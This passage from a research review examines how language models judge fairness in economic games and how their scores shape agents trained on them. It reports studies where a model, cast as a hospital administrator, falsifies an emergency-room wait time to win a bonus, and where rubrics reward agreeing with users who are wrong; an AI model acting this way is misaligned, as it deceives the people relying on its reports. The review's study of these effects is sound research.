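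People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. Raising the cost by roughly 3 points cut their odds of punishing by more than half. The models rarely punished an equal split, but punished a 16 to 14 split about as readily as a 20 to 10 split. Most of them also reacted less to the cost than people did. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more like people than DeepSeek-V3 did. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was more expensive.

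None of the preferences in the worked model explains such a sharp jump. An altruistic observer would not punish at all, since punishment destroys points. An observer who disliked the gap between the two players would not punish a 16 to 14 split, because the punished outcome, 0 to 14, widens the gap from 2 points to 14. Even at 20 to 10, punishment leaves the gap unchanged. Envy of the divider would not turn acceptance into near-certain punishment either, because the divider gets 16 points in the slightly unequal split, only one more than in the equal split. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models apply a learned rule that unfairness deserves punishment. This is closer to the worked model's judge with a fixed penalty, except that the penalty applies to any departure from equality.

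An agent trained by such a judge would have no reason to choose a small departure over a large one, because it would receive the same mark for keeping 16 points as for keeping 20.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the punishment to emotion. In the main experiment, people and models had to rate how positive or negative and how intense their feelings were, both after seeing the split and after deciding. Removing these questions made both less likely to punish. This effect was larger in GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people.

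The comparison shows that asking models to rate their feelings affects their verdicts, but not that they have emotions. Punishing the divider is consistent with a strongly negative rating the model has already written. When participants solved an arithmetic problem instead of rating their feelings, punishment did not increase, but Liu and colleagues report that control only for people. Asking a judge model for an emotional reaction before the score may produce a harsher score.

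*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same 60-trial task with five models and 54 people, as part of a larger study of how unequal rewards and burdens reduce models' stated willingness to help. DeepSeek-V3 again punished most and largely ignored the cost. Llama 3 8B punished often and was little affected by the cost or the size of the inequality, while Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people overall, but punished very unequal splits more often.

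The two studies had consistent results for DeepSeek-V3 but not for GPT-3.5, which was the least human-like model in one and among the most human-like in the other. They also share two authors, so they are not fully independent. Even so, the models differ too much to support a general claim that chat models are harsh judges. GPT-4o, for example, punished nearly every time as a bystander in Li and Shirado's experiment, but only about as often as people did here.

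The cost also makes this task different from ordinary judging, because a judge model in a training loop gives up nothing when it delivers a verdict. The trials with a cost of zero are therefore the closest to ordinary judging, since neither people nor models have a selfish reason to hold back. The points were worth real money only to the people, which may be why most models reacted less to the cost.

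### Which shares models accept as fair

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on divisions of goods that cannot be split. In each problem, four pirates divide ten items, and the prompt states what each item is worth to the model. In one example, the treasure is worth $241 to the model, with $58 in its own share and $17, $73 and $93 in the other three.

A division is **envy-free** if nobody prefers another person's share. This one is not, because two of the other shares are worth more than the $58 share. A division is **proportional** if everyone receives at least a quarter of the total by their own valuation. A quarter is $60.25 here, so the $58 share falls just short. Weaker standards allow a difference of one item. Adding any item worth at least $2.25 would make the share proportional, and removing one item from each of the two better shares (a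 $48 silver brick from one and a $40 diamond from the other) would end the envy. Another weak standard, the **maximin share**, is the most a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the items into four bundles and receiving the worst one.

Han and colleagues gave models the same questions, in the same order, that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. People accepted shares that met only one of the weaker standards about half the time. Most models accepted them far less often, and advanced reasoning models almost never did. But most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did.

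| | Sees only its own share | Sees all shares | "Is your share acceptable?" | "Keep it or swap?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 14B | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 77% | 73% | 58% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

*Share of divisions accepted as fair, from Han and colleagues. The first two columns cover proportional divisions and two weaker standards. In the last column, choosing to keep the share counts as accepting it.*

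Newer or larger models did not match people's answers more closely. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent model tested, gave the same answer as the matched person in 61% of cases, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4. Fine-tuning on human answers did not solve the problem. Phi-4 improved on some questions by repeating the most common human answer, and Gemma 3 27B became much less accurate on the questions about swapping.

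The model is judging its own share, so its strict verdicts are not evidence of a prosocial bias. A model that rejects $58 out of $241 may have a strict idea of fairness, or it may want more for itself. The swaps point to self-interest. When a swap would benefit both sides, models took it more than 80% of the time and people less than half the time. But most models never made a swap that helped the other pirate and left themselves worse off, while a substantial number of people did.

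The wording of the question also changed the standard models applied. Han and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether the share was acceptable, the models mostly compared it with a quarter of the total or checked for envy. When asked whether to swap, they reasoned mainly about their own gain, except where the division was envy-free. The same judge may therefore apply different standards when asked "Is this acceptable?" and "Which is better?" It could use others when dividing the items itself or choosing from a menu of divisions.

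Han and colleagues also described the judge as a generous person who cares about others' well-being, or as a selfish person who cares only about their own. Neither description consistently raised or lowered the models' acceptance of shares. The generous description often raised acceptance of shares that met a weaker standard, as expected of someone willing to settle for less. But in the two Gemini models it lowered acceptance of some envy-free, proportional and very large shares, possibly because a generous person should not want so much. Under the selfish description, the 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 accepted very large shares more often.

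The descriptions applied to the model as the recipient of a share, not to another player it was judging. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a judge would rate the same act differently if the prompt called the agent generous or selfish. Han and colleagues leave judgments by impartial observers to future work.

### Rating a player by its final action

A judge can also be wrong without favouring anyone. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, had models play ultimatum games over $10 with up to five rounds of offers. They told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, and most players wrote out their reasoning before they moved. GPT-4o and three human raters then checked 162 samples of this reasoning, answering yes or no to whether a proposer's offer matched its reasoning, whether a responder's decision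 matched its reasoning, and whether the reasoning matched the player's assigned character.

GPT-4o's answers correlated weakly with the human answers, at 0.28 on average. The correlation was 0.52 for whether an offer matched the proposer's reasoning, but 0.03 for whether a responder's reasoning matched its character. Yadav and colleagues found that GPT-4o often based its rating on the final decision, and passed incoherent reasoning if that decision fitted the rules of the game. For example, such a judge might approve of a "greedy" responder who argues that it should hold out for more and then accepts $5, because accepting half is a sensible move.

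The human benchmark is weak for the ratings on which GPT-4o did worst. The three human raters, who also co-wrote the study, agreed well on whether an action matched the reasoning but poorly on whether the reasoning matched the character. No judge's ratings could correlate strongly with those of raters who disagree with one another. GPT-4o also rated some of its own games and may have favored its own text, although the human raters gave its reasoning high marks too.

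A model that judges players mainly by their last move could appear to have a prosocial bias it lacks, or hide one it has. It may approve of an agent that defects for nine rounds and cooperates in the tenth, although the partner lost heavily, and condemn an agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last. Comparing its judgments of records with the same moves in a different order would distinguish this error from a preference for the partner's interests.

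### From one act to a record of play

A judge that supplies rewards has to evaluate an artificial agent that made many moves to complete a task. Pires and colleagues' prompts instead describe a single act by a person identified by first name, state the recipient's reputation and give the donor no task. The observers in the punishment games see one split, and the models in *Fair Like Us?* judge what they themselves receive. Yadav and colleagues have a model rate artificial players, but for consistency rather than how well they played.

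Applying the reputation norms to a longer game shows how much this gap could matter. Take the ten-round example in which the scripted partner defects only in round 3, and suppose the judge regards the partner as bad only in round 4. If it labels every move separately, the agents collect the following numbers of "good" labels:

| Agent's strategy | Points | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
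|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 27 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Permanent retaliation | 41 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Image scoring favours always-cooperate, stern judging favours tit-for-tat, and the other two norms rank these strategies equally. All four norms rank permanent retaliation far below both, although it earns the most points. If the user had asked for points, a judge using any of these norms would train the agent towards the wrong strategy, and the norms' disagreement about bad recipients would matter little.

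That calculation assumes that the model keeps the same norm when the players are programs and the prompt states a goal. Researchers could test this by changing the donation prompts in steps, first replacing the people with software agents, then saying that the donor's task is to earn as many points as possible, and finally showing ten moves instead of one. A judge that follows the stated task should approve of refusals whenever helping cannot earn the donor anything later. If it still calls those refusals bad after the prompt states the task, it is applying its own norm instead of the user's goal.

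## Whether a model's play predicts its judgments

The worked model relied on the assumption that a chat model judges other players by the same preferences it shows when it plays. Testing this requires the same model to both play and judge, ideally facing the same choice in each role. The studies below come close, but none has a model play an economic game and then score a record of that game.

### Acting and judging in the same situation

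In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared what models do with what they judge to be right in 248 short scenarios. In one, Dana works in hospital administration. Emergency-room waits averaged 38 minutes this quarter, and the state pays a bonus if the average is below 30. The director has said the bonus covers three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can report 38 minutes, report 29 by adjusting the hours staff filled in by hand, or ask for an extension.

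The action prompt casts the model as Dana and has it choose an option by letter. A separate judgment prompt presents the same story in the third person, and the model says which option Dana should choose. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from the research institute Ai2, judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. When told it was Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 trials.

Reblitz-Richardson then looked at 136 scenarios in which OLMo-3 had a stable judgment and chose the wrongful option at least some of the time. In about one in five, it mostly chose an option it had judged wrong.

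That figure overstates the effect of temptation. The selection favours scenarios where a gap is likely, and OLMo-3 also acted against its judgment in about 10% of matching scenarios without the bonus or other incentive. The difference is about 10 percentage points, but its margin of error reaches zero. A more sensitive measure, which uses the probability of each answer, gives a difference of about 5 points, clearly above zero. OLMo-3 also reasoned before judging but acted immediately, so part of the gap may come from the reasoning rather than the change of role.

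A comparison of five models removed that difference by having them answer with only a letter in both roles. It used 586 scenarios, including variants of the original ones, and did not select scenarios based on how the models behaved.

| Model | Gap caused by the incentive | Effect of an order to do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.8 | 61.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.8 | 49.7 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.1 | 60.2 |
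| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.8 | 51.9 |

*Percentage points of probability on the wrongful option, from Reblitz-Richardson. The middle column shows how much the incentive widens the difference between acting and judging.*

The last column shows that the test could detect a large change in every model. The three models without a detectable gap could still have a gap of a point or two. Qwen2.5 is the least certain case, because it showed a gap in the 47 scenarios that tempted it most, but these were too few to rule out that the gap came from how they were selected.

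Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ai2's Tulu 3 were tuned from the same pretrained weights, but only Meta's model has the gap. Tulu 3 had no gap even after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of Ai2's tuning. The tuning recipe therefore affects whether a model acts on its own judgment, although we can't tell from this comparison which part of the recipe is responsible. We can also infer little about one chat model from a test of another, even if both share a base model.

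Predicting a judge's verdicts from its play requires knowing the whole difference between the roles, not only the part the incentive adds. OLMo-3 leaned about 4 points further towards the wrongful option when acting than when judging, even without an incentive, and roughly 6 points further with the incentive. Other measures give much larger numbers. In a 2025 test by George Strakhov and the Claude model, which Reblitz-Richardson cites, 47.6% of 351 choices changed between the roles, but the test took only one answer per role, so some of the changes are random variation.

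The judgments were not fixed either. OLMo-3 changed its preferred option in 30% of scenarios when Reblitz-Richardson reworded the third-person story.

When Llama and OLMo-3 reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved closer to their own judgments. Compared with restating the facts at similar length, this reasoning lowered the probability of the wrongful option by 35 percentage points in Llama and 8 in OLMo-3. OLMo-3 usually ran out of space before it finished.

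It is less clear whether reasoning makes a model kinder or only more obedient to rules. In 264 further scenarios, following a written approval rule allowed harm to an absent third party. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to prevent the harm in 54% of cases without reasoning and 25% with reasoning. When it reasoned, its judgments mostly agreed with its actions. A judge that reasons may therefore give more weight to a rule in its prompt, even when following the rule allows harm.

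Most of these scenarios are workplace dilemmas about honesty, shortcuts or harm, and the wrongful option breaks a clear norm. Defecting in an anonymous prisoner's dilemma is less clearly wrong. The scenarios closest to economic games involve choosing between favouring one's own group and treating people fairly. OLMo-3 acted against its judgment in 21% of the 24 such scenarios that Reblitz-Richardson selected, but the rate depended on which model wrote the scenario. It was 38% for those written by GPT and zero for those written by Claude.

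### Choosing payoffs and making moves

The models that Abels and colleagues tested looked altruistic in simple allocation choices but selfish in social dilemmas. This could be because choices in the dilemmas can affect later rounds. To rule this out, the researchers used preferences estimated from the simple choices to predict the models' choices in the final round of the dilemmas.

Because the prompt disclosed the partner's rule, a final move is very close to a direct choice between payoffs. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.5 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing all 10 tokens then leaves the player 5 tokens worse off and the partner 8 better off. A player with an altruism weight of 1 should contribute everything, and one with a weight near zero should contribute nothing. This example leaves out the environmental outcome that the real games also had.

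In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves in the final round than their simple choices predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse Glimmer and Qwen in the public goods game. Their simple choices implied fairly balanced payoffs, but in play they earned a lot and left their partners with little.

Partners did better in the other two games, but self-interest can explain why. In the collective-risk game, both players can lose part of their money if they together contribute too little, so a selfish player has a reason to contribute. In the common-pool game, taking too much lowers the player's own return.

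The models therefore seem to choose differently when the same kind of trade-off appears as a move in a game. One possible reason is that having rules, rounds and an opponent leads a model to play for points. Another is that the games made several objectives compete at once. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they could not test how much the wording mattered.

Their persona experiments suggest that simple choices between payoffs may also be harder to control with instructions than play in the games. Some persona prompts told the models to care only about money, whether their own, the other player's or both. The models' choices then implied a weight on money of about 98% in the games, but only 63% in the simple choices. Personas that gave no importance to the environment still produced an average environmental weight of 21% in the simple choices, compared with 3%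 in the games.

If judging is more like choosing between payoffs than like playing, a judge told to count only points may still consider other outcomes. Abels and colleagues did not test judges, but their results make it risky to assume that a model will follow a goal as closely when judging as when playing.

### Producing a division and choosing one from a menu

A model can also give different answers depending on whether it has to find a good outcome or only recognise one. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 for the fairest way to divide goods among people who value them differently. One of their examples has two people and three goods:

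| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to Ann** | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| **Value to Ben** | 35 | 40 | 25 |

*The values are from Hosseini and Khanna; the names are added here.*

Giving Ann goods 1 and 3 and Ben good 2 produces the highest total value, 120, but Ann gets 80 and Ben 40. Giving Ann good 3 and Ben good 1, and throwing away good 2, leaves each with 35. This equal division lowers the total by 50 and is harder to find, because it requires giving neither person their favourite good and discarding one.

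Hosseini and Khanna gave each model ten problems from a 2007 experiment with people, repeating each problem 100 times. When the models had to produce a division themselves, they rarely chose equality for its own sake. In one problem, only one division gave everyone exactly the same value, but it had no other advantage. A third of people proposed it, while GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B never did.

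When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of four or five divisions, the results changed for GPT-4o and Claude, which chose the equal division in that same problem more than 80% of the time. Across the five problems in this test, Gemini chose perfectly equal divisions in less than 2% of its answers and Llama in less than 1%. Gemini usually preferred the division with the highest total value.

Part of the change probably comes from ability. The models' explanations contain errors in comparing values and describe giving goods one at a time to people who value them highly, which rarely produces an equal division. GPT-4o and Claude may have preferred equality all along but failed to find an equal division until a menu listed one. The menu alone does not create a preference for equality, since Gemini and Llama still ignored the equal option.

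Judging resembles choosing from the menu because the judge reads finished outcomes and does not have to work out how to reach them. A judge that compares a 50 to 0 record with a 30 to 30 record has a menu of two. The resemblance is weaker when the judge scores one record at a time, because a judge that sees only the 50 to 0 record has to work out that 30 to 30 was possible. A model that never shows a preference for equality in play could therefore show one in its verdicts, and more strongly when comparing records than when scoring them one at a time.

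However, the prompt in this experiment was to choose the fairest division. A judge deciding which agent earned the most points is answering a different question, even if it chooses from the same options.

Unlike a judge, a player also has a stake in the outcome. When Hosseini and Khanna made the model one of the recipients, all four models changed their proposals, whereas people's did not change significantly. The models favoured themselves in some problems and gave up value to benefit others in other problems. Removing a model's stake can therefore make its choices more or less generous towards a particular person.

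### Advising someone else

An adviser, like a judge, assesses a choice whose consequences fall on someone else. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, asked text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, for advice on how to play the dictator and ultimatum games. Across about 600,000 prompts, the model advised dictators to give an average of €6.44 out of €10, more than twice the usual human gift. It advised proposers in the ultimatum game to offer €4.13, close to the human average.

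The advice to dictators was also more generous than the model's own play. Schmidt and colleagues cite an experiment by Johnson and Obradovich in which GPT-3.5, playing as the dictator, gave about as much as people do. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* describes an experiment by Horton in which text-davinci-003 consistently chose the outcome with the highest total payoff when the prompt set no goal. A preference for the highest total cannot explain the advice either, because every split of €10 has the same total.

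The model was much less likely to recommend punishment. At its lowest randomness setting, it almost never advised responders to reject an offer, and even at the highest setting its rejection rate seldom exceeded 10%. In *Outraged AI*, by contrast, GPT-3.5 as a bystander punished unequal splits far more often than people did. The two experiments used different games and probably different versions of the model, but together they show that a general label such as "generous" or "harsh" would predict little.

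A misunderstanding of the rules may have influenced the model's advice on the ultimatum game. When Schmidt and colleagues asked how much a proposer would have after a responder rejected an offer of €2, the model consistently answered €10 instead of zero. They also compared its advice with how people play, although people may recommend more generosity than they practise.

A model's advice can be less generous than its own play. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B offered an AI far more when playing for itself than it recommended offering when advising a person. Acting for a client may lead a model to take that client's side, and a judge could do the same if its prompt presents the agent as the user's representative.

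### Expecting people to be too generous

A judge may also need to know how people usually behave, for instance to decide whether an agent played reasonably. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability*, tested how well chatbots forecast people's choices between their own interests and those of others. GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly identified three main groups: people who act selfishly, people who avoid inequality and people who are fully altruistic. But both underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism.

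In the 2023 preprint *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, GPT-4 had to estimate how many people would give each share of the money, in steps of 10%. It correctly predicted three peaks in the distribution, but its estimates of their size were imprecise. Asking a model to predict people's choices as an observer therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, and in Shapira's comparison a prompt of this kind did not remove the base models' advantage either.

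A judge that overestimates how generous people are can be too strict. Suppose it predicts that people give 40% on average in the dictator game, when the true figure is 28%. An agent that gives 30% is slightly more generous than average, but the judge rates it as selfish. If the developer uses these ratings for training, the agent learns to give more than people do, even though the developer asked only for normal behaviour.

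The same overestimate of cooperation can favour selfish play when the judge uses its forecast to calculate what a move was worth. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the standard matrix, defecting earns 1 + p points more than cooperating, where p is the chance that the other player cooperates. If p is 37% but the judge expects 65%, it will calculate an advantage of 1.65 points instead of 1.37. A judge that rewards expected points would then overvalue defection.

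Developers could reduce both errors by putting data from real people in the prompt. Hosseini and Khanna found that telling models how many people had chosen each division significantly changed which division the models chose most often. But if the task has nothing to do with human norms, such data may only distract the judge from the goal.

### Why a selfish player may not reward selfish play

In most of these cases, models are more prosocial when they evaluate, advise or choose between payoffs than when they act or play. But three of Reblitz-Richardson's five models had no detectable gap under pressure, Gemini and Llama ignored equal divisions even when choosing from a menu, and Llama 3.3 70B gave selfish advice.

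The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because the studies measured different things, but their consequences for a judge differ greatly. A change of 2 to 6 percentage points in the probability of an answer would affect few verdicts, mainly close ones. A change in the altruism weight from 0 to 1, as in the study by Abels and colleagues, could reverse a verdict, because it would raise a judge's score for the 30 to 30 record from 30 to 60, above its score for the 50 to 0 record.

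The large difference is the more relevant warning because it comes from the task closest to economic games. However, the task tested only three open models of around 30 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The models also chose directly between payoffs, which is different from judging another agent.

Recent models that defect in one-shot games do so mostly when told to maximise their own points. If these models follow instructions as closely when judging, they should reward defection when they are told to score only the agent's points, and penalise it when they are told to score fairness. Following instructions would explain the selfish play and both verdicts, without any fixed preference for selfishness.

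If the prompt only asks whether the agent "played well", the model has to choose a standard, and it may not apply the selfish goal from its own games. The simple choices in the study by Abels and colleagues suggest that it may count both players' points. In the reputation experiments, nearly all models disapproved of refusing to help a person in good standing. A model that always defects as a player could therefore give a defector a low score.

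A direct test would have a model play a game and then, in a new conversation, score records of other agents making the same choices. Both prompts would state the same goal and allow the same amount of reasoning. Researchers could estimate one altruism weight from the moves and another from the scores. Repeating the test without a stated goal would show whether the two weights differ by default or only because players and judges usually receive different instructions.

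## Agents trained on a language model's scores

A judge's bias affects an agent only if the agent learns from the judge's verdicts. The 2023 experiments by Kwon and colleagues are still the closest match to the question, because their agents play economic games and a language model supplies the rewards. However, the judge was text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model older than ChatGPT, so the experiments are mostly outdated as evidence about judges. Later experiments use newer judges, but mainly to train conversational agents.

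### Learning which offers to reject

Kwon's prompt has four parts: the task, the user's objective, the agent's behaviour, and a question about whether the behaviour meets the objective. A parser turns the judge's "Yes" or "No" into a reward of 1 or 0.

In the ultimatum game, the agent is the responder and must learn which offers a particular user would reject. The simulated users include the student and the wealthier person mentioned earlier, with thresholds of 30% and 60% of the sum. The prompt contains either ten decisions labelled as desirable or undesirable, or one labelled decision with a short explanation, but it never states the user's rule.

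With ten examples, the judge was about as accurate as a small conventional classifier trained on the same data. With one example and an explanation, only the judge remained accurate. Without the explanation, its accuracy dropped by about 32%. The trained agents were about as accurate as the labels they learned from.

The 60% user is more informative about prosocial bias, because this user rejects an equal split. An altruistic judge would object, since a rejection leaves both players with nothing. An inequality-averse judge that took the responder's side would also object, because under Fehr and Schmidt's formula the responder never gains by rejecting half or more. A judge that labels this user's decisions correctly must therefore be following the examples. Across the objectives in this game, 91% of the labels were correct, which suggests that the judge mostly followed them.

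Another simulated user accepts only an exactly equal split. Kwon and colleagues report that the judge and the classifier both learned this objective perfectly, and they call the result trivial. It is probably trivial because randomly generated offers are almost never exactly half, so rejecting every offer is nearly always right. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the judge understands or favours equality.

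### Matrix games with and without an objective

Kwon and colleagues then used four two-player games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the battle of the sexes, and chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. This time the prompt contained no examples. It listed a game's four outcomes and asked which of them satisfied a named objective:

- **Total welfare:** the players' combined reward is as high as possible.
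- **Equality:** both players receive the same reward.
- **Rawlsian fairness:** the worse-off player receives as much as possible.
- **Pareto-optimality:** neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

For comparison, another version of the prompt named no objective and asked only which options the two players should select.

| | No objective named | Objective named |
|---|---|---|
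| **Correct labels from the judge** | 19% | 61% |
| **Correct choices by trained agents** | 54% | 88% |

*Averages over games and objectives, from Kwon and colleagues. An answer from the judge scored zero if it included any wrong outcome.*

The agents did better than the judge because an agent had to find only one correct outcome, while the judge had to avoid naming any wrong ones. With a named objective, the agents always chose correctly for total welfare and equality, and 75% of the time for the other two objectives. The judge gave a partly wrong definition of Rawlsian fairness, confusing it with the least a player can get when the opponent maximises its own reward.

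The comparison suggests that naming the objective matters a great deal, although the prompt without an objective, as printed, also leaves out the request to think step by step.

The appendix offers little evidence that a preference for fairness explains the judge's choices when it was given no objective. Kwon and colleagues write that the choices were much like random guessing, and that the judge's responses often contained invented payoffs and incoherent reasoning. They do not report how often it chose each outcome, so we cannot tell whether its errors favoured fair outcomes.

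Even the results with a named objective are weak evidence about prosocial bias. In a prisoner's dilemma with the standard matrix, mutual cooperation satisfies all four objectives, so an agent that always picked it would count as correct. None of the objectives is to maximize one player's points. The agent also chose the joint outcome, in effect moving for both players, so it never faced the temptation to defect.

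### Pushovers and hard bargainers

The third task does include an objective that favours one side. An agent called Alice negotiates with a fixed partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls. The items are worth different amounts to each of them, and neither sees the other's values. Each can earn at most 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

Kwon and colleagues trained an agent, Alice, in four negotiating styles. They gave the judge three sample negotiations per style, each with a yes-or-no answer and a short explanation, but no definitions of the styles.

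| Style | What counts as success | Alice's points minus Bob's | Negotiations ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-over | Alice earns less than Bob | −2.95 | 100% |
| Versatile | Alice never repeats a proposal | 0.17 | 98% |
| Stubborn | Alice keeps repeating a proposal | 1.36 | 82% |
| Competitive | Alice earns more than Bob | 2.92 | 88% |

*Averages from Kwon and colleagues.*

Training on the same judge's scores produced one agent that lost by about 3 points and another that won by about 3. If the judge had a prosocial bias, three examples were enough to keep that bias from spoiling the competitive agent. Across the four styles, the agents met their objective 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward. A pilot study gave a similar result. Ten people each picked a style and labelled three examples, and on a five-point scale they rated the agent trained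 on their labels 3.7 and one trained on the reversed labels 1.6.

"Competitive" here means beating Bob, not earning as many points as possible. An agent that wins 4 to 3 gets a "yes" and one that loses 8 to 9 gets a "no", although the second earned twice as much. Every version of the task also has a stated goal, so the results show that a judge can reward competitive play when examples make clear that the user wants it, but not what the judge would reward if the user had asked only for a good negotiator.

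### Social agents trained on GPT-4o's scores

In newer work, the judge gives more detailed scores than yes or no. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play characters with private social goals in conversations such as negotiations or attempts at persuasion. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and scored how much every remark contributed to the character's goal, to the relationship between the characters, and to several other dimensions. A second model learned to predict these scores from the conversation so far, and its predictions served as the reward.

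Yu and colleagues trained separate agents on different dimensions, which shows how the choice of what to score changes behaviour.

| Reward used in training | Relationship | Financial benefit | Goal completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only imitation of GPT conversations | 2.49 | 0.56 | 6.76 |
| Relationship | 3.61 | 0.59 | 7.24 |
| Goal completion | 2.49 | 0.91 | 7.21 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge seeking | 3.41 | 1.16 | 7.81 |

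*GPT-4o's scores on 14 difficult scenarios, from Yu and colleagues.*

An agent rewarded for the relationship got along better with its partner and gained less financially than one rewarded for the goal. This measured tilt towards agreeable behaviour reflects the developers' choice to reward that dimension. Agreeableness does not always reduce financial gain, since the agent trained on all three dimensions had the highest financial score.

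Rewarding the relationship raised the goal-completion score as much as rewarding the goal itself. Pleasant relations may help a character get what it wants, but GPT-4o may also be overrating goal completion in friendly conversations, which would be a prosocial bias in the judge.

Human ratings offer a partial check on GPT-4o's scores. When Yu and colleagues added the relationship and knowledge rewards to the goal reward, GPT-4o's goal score rose by 0.60, from 7.21 to 7.81, but the human score rose by only 0.09, from 5.80 to 5.89. People also scored every agent they rated 1.4 to 1.9 points lower than GPT-4o did. Four other language models also rated the agent with the combined reward higher. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent had not just learned to score well with one judge, although judges from different companies could share the same preference.

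Length is another possible cause. The agent with the combined reward averaged 77 words per remark, compared with 52 for the agent trained on the goal alone, and language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. Humans did not rate the agent trained only on the relationship, though their ratings of it would have been the most useful comparison for prosocial bias.

### Rewards that favour agreement

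Sometimes the reward rule itself favors cooperation, regardless of any bias in the judge. In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a Qwen model debated a dilemma with opposing personas, such as one that wants to cut costs and one that wants the best quality. GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had agreed on a concrete plan within seven turns. It then scored a summary of the plan from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a broad objective that includes support for the well-being of others. Negotiations without an agreement received zero.

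The training method samples eight attempts at the same negotiation, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. An attempt that ends without agreement scores 0, whether the agent walked away from a bad compromise or argued in circles. Suppose seven attempts reach agreement and score 3, and one fails. The failed attempt is about two and a half standard deviations below the average, so training strongly discourages whatever the agent said in it.

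Anantaprayoon and colleagues report that conflict resolution improved substantially. Training rewarded this outcome, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini favours agreement by default. A developer who used the same rule to train a negotiator for one side would penalise every refusal, including sensible ones.

A judge's grading instructions can also bias it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into rubrics, the written criteria a judge uses to grade. The researchers never mentioned agreement with the user, but some rubrics rewarded it. The rubric for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

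For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a judge's scores for 1,000 steps, once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. They measured inappropriate agreement, which is when the model fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. The rate was 39.9% when the rubric emphasised the value, 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite, and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The gap between the value and its opposite grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. All 20 values showed a gap in the same direction, and the largest was 6 points, for supportiveness.

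The researchers had searched about 3,600 values for ones likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment also measured replies to chat users, not moves in games. Still, it suggests that if a developer asks a model to write criteria for judging whether a game agent is a "good team player", the criteria may reward avoiding conflict even where the task requires hard bargaining.

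### Negotiators trained without a judge

Several recent projects avoid the problem by calculating the reward from the deal itself. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a seller's reward is mainly what the deal is worth to the seller, with a fixed penalty for reaching no deal and small penalties for malformed turns and delay. The researchers did not reward individual turns because that would require a judge or a rule of thumb that "bakes in the strategy prior", meaning assumptions about how to negotiate. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also uses rule-based rewards.

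Such rewards can produce very hard bargainers. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter agent captured more than twice the share of the gains from trade that much larger models did, including a version of GPT-5.4. Any agreeable habits the model started with did not prevent it from bargaining this hard.

Training on game points doesn't always produce selfish agents. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models in social dilemmas with a method that accounts for how the other players learn. The trained agent guided opponents that were also learning towards cooperation that benefited both sides. So if an agent cooperates after training on a language model's scores, that doesn't prove the model is a prosocial judge.

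None of these projects trained the same agent in the same game once on points and once on a language model's scores. That comparison would show how much of the agent's behaviour came from the judge.

### Welfare measures as feedback to a model that writes policies

Two studies by Víctor Gallego look similar, but in them the language model writes the program that controls the players and never judges anyone. A simulator runs the program and calculates the results, which the model uses to revise its code. The studies are relevant because they test what happens when a model is given measures of welfare and equality.

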